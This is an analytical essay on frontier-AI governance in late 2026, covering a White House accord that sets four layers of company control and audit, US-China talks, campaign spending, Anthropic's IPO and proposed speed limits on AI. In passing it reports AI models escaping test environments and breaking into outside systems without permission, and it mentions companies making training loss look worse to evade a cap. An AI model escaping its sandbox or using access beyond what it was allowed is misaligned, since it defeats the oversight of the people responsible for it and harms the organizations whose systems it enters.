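Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Altman was giving a speech at a company product event that day.

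The text takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
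2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering this, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

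Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, a poor comparison because no court can apply the accord. A company that misled investors about its controls might face a lawsuit, but the accord gives no agency the power to fine a company for skipping an audit. The same day, Trump signed an executive order, which does have legal force, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

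The accord's structure resembles the way publicly traded American companies generally check their finances, through internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. That system is well tested, but it works partly because regulators oversee the auditors, detailed standards define correct accounts, and executives can go to prison for fraud. AI auditors do not yet have agreed standards for deciding whether a model is safe.

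Under the reported terms, the auditors' findings go to the company's own board. This may not be enough, as a *New York Times* report published on the day of the signing shows. According to Basu's summary, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, but it might also have deferred to the executives, who know the technology better.

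### The proposals and the texts compared

The table sets the executives' main requests beside the closest passages in the September agreements.

| What the executives asked for | What the texts contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's (Amodei, supported by Altman) | An external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Continuous presence and a defined level of access |
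| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies (Amodei) | Regular meetings of six American companies to set standards | Any limit on speed, and companies from other democracies |
| Rapid incident reporting and secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts (Altman) | A channel for AI incidents between the United States and China | Other countries, operators and experts, and a definition of an incident |
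| Coordination with China on pacing AI (Amodei) | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Any commitment to act on what the two sides discuss |
| Common tests for loss of control and misuse (Amodei) | Monitoring of each company's models by the company itself | Shared tests and a shared threshold for danger |
| A government power to block unacceptable models (Amodei, in June) | A reference to possible future laws | The power itself |

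Every request has some counterpart in the texts, but the texts omit the part of each request that would have constrained someone. The accord comes closest to what the executives wanted on outside evaluation. Amodei later compared this with his embedded evaluators, and it does move in that direction, but a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and sees only what managers choose to show.

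By September 12, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both called for evaluators, had already made promises that went beyond the accord. The accord matters more for Google, Meta and xAI, if they carry it out.

Zuckerberg and Huang also signed the accord, though Zuckerberg had not wanted to join a coordinated slowdown and Huang had objected to the growing alarm. Both presumably believed it would not affect the pace of development. Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

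### Did the executives cause any of this?

The case that business leaders influenced policy is weakest for the dialogue with China. In May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack and four before Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. Newspapers had reported the September date by July. The White House also wrote of the "next" exchange, suggesting that the conversation had already started. The dialogue would very probably have gone ahead even if both executives had stayed silent in September.

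Business leaders' influence on the incident channel is less clear. Bessent was working on the channel a week after Amodei's essay, long enough for the essay to have had some effect, but Amodei mainly asked China to coordinate on the pace of development. Altman's speech about incident reporting and secure channels is a closer match, but he gave it several days after the Americans had made their proposal, so it could at most have strengthened support for something officials already wanted.

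The AI channel also fit into a broader effort by China and the United States to stabilize their relationship. At the same summit, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The summer's incidents would have given officials a practical reason to include AI, since a government could mistake an attack by foreign agents acting without instructions for an act of war. In *Part 2*, Amodei applauded the hotline without claiming credit for it.

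*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) links the agreement to "weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation by prominent people in technology and politics. The agreement did follow those calls, but the sequence of events began before those weeks.

The executives have a better claim to have influenced the accord. Nothing similar was publicly in preparation before September. The June order concerned the testing of models before release, while the accord deals with how companies supervise themselves, including during training, which Amodei had wanted outsiders to examine. The accord also uses the word "evaluator," which is unusual in corporate auditing and suggests that somebody who knew the AI safety debate contributed to the text. This evidence is thin, because organizations like METR had been using the word for years and the reported terms do not include Amodei's most distinctive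 phrase, about access like an employee's.

The accord's clause about models that break into other systems has a clearer origin in a series of disclosures by the companies themselves. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures, and officials would have had reason to ask for such a clause even if no executive had published an essay.

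The incidents do not explain the timing so well. Hugging Face suffered the attack in July and Meta disclosed its incident by early August, but the White House did not gather the companies until the end of September. Coxon's resignation, a week of intense news coverage and the calls by Altman and Amodei all came in between. Any of these could have turned a technical problem into a political one, and they happened too close together to separate their effects. Coxon's posts came first and reached the most people, so he probably contributed at least as much to the pressure as the two chief executives did.

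The signers seem to have been thinking about public opinion. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Trump also had an electoral reason to listen, because the midterm elections were five weeks away. A voluntary accord let him show concern about AI without accepting the new rules he had spent the month rejecting. This motive is plausible, but Zuckerberg's and Huang's remarks do not prove that Trump had it.

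Officials gave the executives little credit for the accord. Sacks, a Trump adviser, attributed it to Trump's leadership. According to Basu, Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. Altman and Amodei had done much to make that division public. On this reading, their calls helped bring about the accord, partly because the White House saw them as a problem to contain.

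The calls may even have made binding rules less likely in the short run. Amodei was already unpopular with Trump's supporters, and his support for a measure could give the administration a reason to resist it. The June order, which came before the September campaign, gave the government some part in examining new models, while the accord left this to the companies and the auditors they work with. But Trump had opposed new AI rules since his first day back in office, so his position can be explained without hostility to Amodei.

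Despite the public warnings of 2023 and 2025, the Trump administration spent its first year removing rules. It changed course after the hacking skills of one model, Mythos, became a security problem, and again after the summer's incidents. Each time, officials had new evidence that they could not easily dismiss, much of it from the companies' own disclosures. Those disclosures may have influenced governments more than the chief executives' calls for a slowdown did.

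The skeptics were right about the main point, since neither the summit nor the accord limited how fast anyone may develop AI. Their reasons are harder to assess. Hoffman doubted that such fierce rivals could coordinate, but six of them signed a common text within weeks, once it committed them to little. Others thought China would never accept a slowdown, and the summit did not test that either, because no published account suggests that the United States proposed one.

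## Money, elections and new proposals, October to December 2026

By early December, no government had limited the pace of AI development. But Amodei and OpenAI had begun proposing how a limit might work, and American voters had elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI.

### After the September agreements

The United States and China began their AI dialogue in November but were still developing a channel for warning each other about incidents. Until the channel is ready, officials who learn of a runaway model will have to rely on ordinary diplomatic and military contacts.

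The White House accord is harder to track, because each company's outside auditor reports to that company's own board. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do that before the accord existed. Google, Meta and xAI would be a better test. If one of them delayed a model because of an auditor's findings, the delay would be partly due to the accord.

*Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic also held back its next big model for six weeks, and that the company described the delay as a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Six weeks is very short compared with the extra year or two Amodei wanted for safety research. Still, Anthropic's stated purpose was to slow AI self-improvement, whereas OpenAI had delayed Astra to strengthen particular safeguards. Anthropic's delay was voluntary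 (step 3 on the five-step scale) and supports Yoshua Bengio's point that the companies can slow down when they want to.

In mid-October Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark renewed the company's call for regulation. He said Trump opposed the idea but China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). China regulates AI at home, but that is different from accepting an international limit on how fast its models improve.

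### The campaign groups

Leading the Future is the best-known super PAC on the industry's side. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. By its own count, it raised $125 million that year. It wants a single national set of AI rules to replace differing state laws. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into separate groups focused on state elections, The New York Times reported.

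Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his donation still makes the company's position harder to interpret. OpenAI and Leading the Future have both asked for national rules. A national law could be stricter than California's, or it could mainly stop states from passing anything stronger.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. The group supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. It ran early advertisements for two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts and Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The group also favors export controls on chips, so the donation supported Anthropic's policy on China as well as on safety.

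Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. It thought AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Both judgments can be true. A group's success rate depends heavily on which candidates it picks, and in an election with a large national swing, many of those candidates would have had the same result without its help. To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without it. The results do show that a large budget was not enough to get the industry what it wanted, which fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about lobbying.

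Public opinion helps explain why the industry's money had limited effect. In an AP-NORC survey published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. It cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

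But people can worry about something without voting on it. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. These are all domestic problems that a legislator could address without mentioning China or loss of control. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American laboratories.

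The national swing toward the Democrats probably affected the election results much more than either money or opinions about AI. Public opinion about AI is likely to matter more now, because new members of Congress know that voting for AI regulation carries little risk with voters.

### Warning people and selling shares

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale, worth about $81 billion, was the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

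Before the sale, Anthropic had warned prospective investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to WPS News' *Anthropic Tells Investors Its AI Could Threaten Humanity* (2026). American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and doing so helps protect them from shareholder lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, although they had said much the same for years without any legal reason to.

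In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. This disclosure could worry safety researchers while encouraging investors to buy.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life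 Institute. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

The same center had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, but the charge about the dropped commitments does not depend on his motives. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, but withdrew the promise as its models became more dangerous.

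In his November essay, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He argues that a company that behaves responsibly attracts talented people, and that its rivals then copy it to compete for them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

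Some evidence supports this theory, since OpenAI and later the companies that made promises in Seoul followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. But if the theory is right, rivals will also notice when Anthropic drops a commitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the strategy also draws other companies into the race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate," so he thinks persuading others to adopt them would not be worth speeding up the race.

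Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Selling shares to the public probably makes that harder. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally weigh its mission against profit, but its directors would still face many angry shareholders if it stopped. It will soon have more shareholders, because it joins the Nasdaq-100 stock index on December 21, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. Funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, which will give more financiers a stake in frontier AI.

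### Amodei's principles for legislation

In the same essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Models and companies would undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier of AI more generally.

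Risk assessments, tests and evaluators would mostly extend existing rules and promises. The limits on speed are the larger change. In September Amodei had left these to an agreement among companies and governments, but now he wanted them in legislation. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Amodei favors both state and federal measures. A legal limit would avoid much of the antitrust problem.

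Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. He opposes letting companies escape liability by showing that they complied with the federal law. He also disagrees with those who think liability alone is enough, as David Sacks has suggested. These positions are some evidence against regulatory capture, since a company that mainly wanted protection would ask Congress to block state laws and limit lawsuits.

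None of the five elements would bind another country. Amodei still supports coordination with China, but the three additional bills he backs concern chips, according to Mowshowitz. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales to rival countries, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment. Knowing where chips are could help verify a future agreement, but all three bills would make Chinese officials more suspicious of such an agreement.

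### How to measure the speed of AI

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide speed limits based on several measures, including perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word or piece that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

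Loss has practical advantages as a basis for regulation. Companies already track it, and it remains useful after models have learned to pass the usual tests. A company can also check it before the later stages of training, so a regulator could intervene before the model is finished.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's data on pretraining loss and explained why he thought a limit on loss alone would fail. Pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for doing tasks such as programming well. A company could also make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. If governments capped loss, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier.

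Dina reports that Kaplan's example comes from OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, better than o3's 0.902. But o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, was far stronger at mathematics and programming. A regulator looking only at loss would have considered GPT-4.5 more advanced.

This is a good objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki also wanted other measures. A law could combine loss with test results and the computing power used for reinforcement learning. The companies would still have reason to argue about the combination, since each knows which measure would restrict it first.

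Anthropic also disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in Biden's revoked order and in California's law. A developer needs only one larger model to fall under the California law, so Anthropic may still be covered. In June Amodei had proposed using computing power to decide which models to test, but a threshold of 10^26 would miss many of the world's best models. Congress would need to set it much lower or use a different measure.

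### Jaan Tallinn's call for a moratorium

Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, asked for more than the company's chief executive had. In a BBC interview reported on December 5, he called for a global regulatory framework and a moratorium on training new models, according to Faisal. Tallinn said AI was helping to build more capable AI and that "that process needs to stop." Under his proposal, companies could keep using their existing models.

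Tallinn said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control, but he did not say how likely that failure was. He thought governments had become more aware of the danger but had done little about it.

His stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion. If a moratorium reduced the share price by a tenth, he would lose $1.8 billion on paper, so financial interest does not explain his position well. He had worried about AI for more than a decade and signed the 2023 pause letter. But his money helped create one of the companies he now wants governments to stop.

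Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. Tallinn's proposed worldwide moratorium would address that objection if other countries complied, but it would need a kind of verification that no government has yet agreed to. OpenAI's proposed limits are easier to adopt because companies could start without a treaty, but the limits would do little about a foreign developer that refused to join.

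The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reported that Tallinn did see one encouraging sign in the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. He was probably referring to the June export controls, which show that a government can act quickly. But in that case one government acted alone against a domestic company, restricting a finished model that it later allowed back on the market. A moratorium on training would have to cover work that companies do in private, and the Chinese government would have to impose one too.

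### The vote at the United Nations

In September, Finland and Norway had already led a 22-country declaration calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release. It also raised the possibility of an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. These ideas were close to what OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023. But Britain, the United States and China did not sign, and without the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, the signatories could do little more than state their position.

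In November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dates the vote to November 25, the date of the UN's press release. But the committee probably voted on November 24, because RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reported the result when it was still the middle of the night in New York. RAPSI counted only 42 abstentions.

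The draft supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its yearly Global Dialogue, and affirms the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. It focuses on what poorer countries want, such as access to technology, help building their own AI industries, and protection for cultural and linguistic diversity. It would not limit frontier models or set up inspections.

The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand opposed the draft. American diplomats said it favored particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada described its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, as mainly procedural. Cuba defended the draft, saying developing countries needed a meaningful part in setting the rules.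 Mexico voted for it, while Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next dialogue.

Not all of the 57 countries were voting against AI safety rules. Norway opposed the draft two months after helping lead the declaration in favor of mandatory tests. Russia, which introduced the draft, had just helped remove the strongest language from an agreement on autonomous weapons.

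Even so, governments are finding it harder to agree on AI at the UN than in 2025, when they created the panel and the dialogue without a vote. The full General Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December. If it passes, it will keep AI on the UN agenda (step 2) but will not be legally binding. Its reported contents include nothing like what Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for in September. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that some opponents had objected to language about a few companies and countries controlling the technology.

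### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some members already have detailed demands. On September 10, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, called for a federal AI agency like the ones for nuclear power and aviation. He wanted criminal penalties for developers who release a model without certification. Certified systems would need kill switches and could not rewrite themselves without human permission. He also asked for mandatory insurance, whistleblower protections and hearings with researchers.

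Khanna was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Altman's interview with Fortune came a day later, and Amodei's essay the day after that. By the morning of September 11, a growing number of lawmakers were calling for new rules because of warnings from Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). The timing suggests that employees did more than the chief executives to create this demand. The executives may have more influence on the bills, now that Amodei has given legislators an outline.

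Passing a strong law will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so supporters would need many Republicans.

In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, and within days both houses of Congress overrode him with more than two-thirds of the vote. Members of both parties consider that bill essential, so it is a good place to attach other measures. In early December 2026 lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the new defense bill, but The Washington Sun reported that they were seeking Trump's approval first.

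Trump would be more likely to sign a law requiring internal controls and outside audits, based on the accord he negotiated. He might demand limits on state AI laws in return. Leading the Future would welcome that exchange, but Amodei has said he opposes it in most areas. If they cannot agree and Trump vetoes a stronger bill, the laws in California and New York will stay in force, though his administration can keep challenging them in court.

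Any treaty with China would still depend on Trump, because Congress cannot negotiate one. But congressional committees can hold hearings without his approval. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to call Altman and Amodei to testify, and to subpoena records of auditors' findings under the accord.
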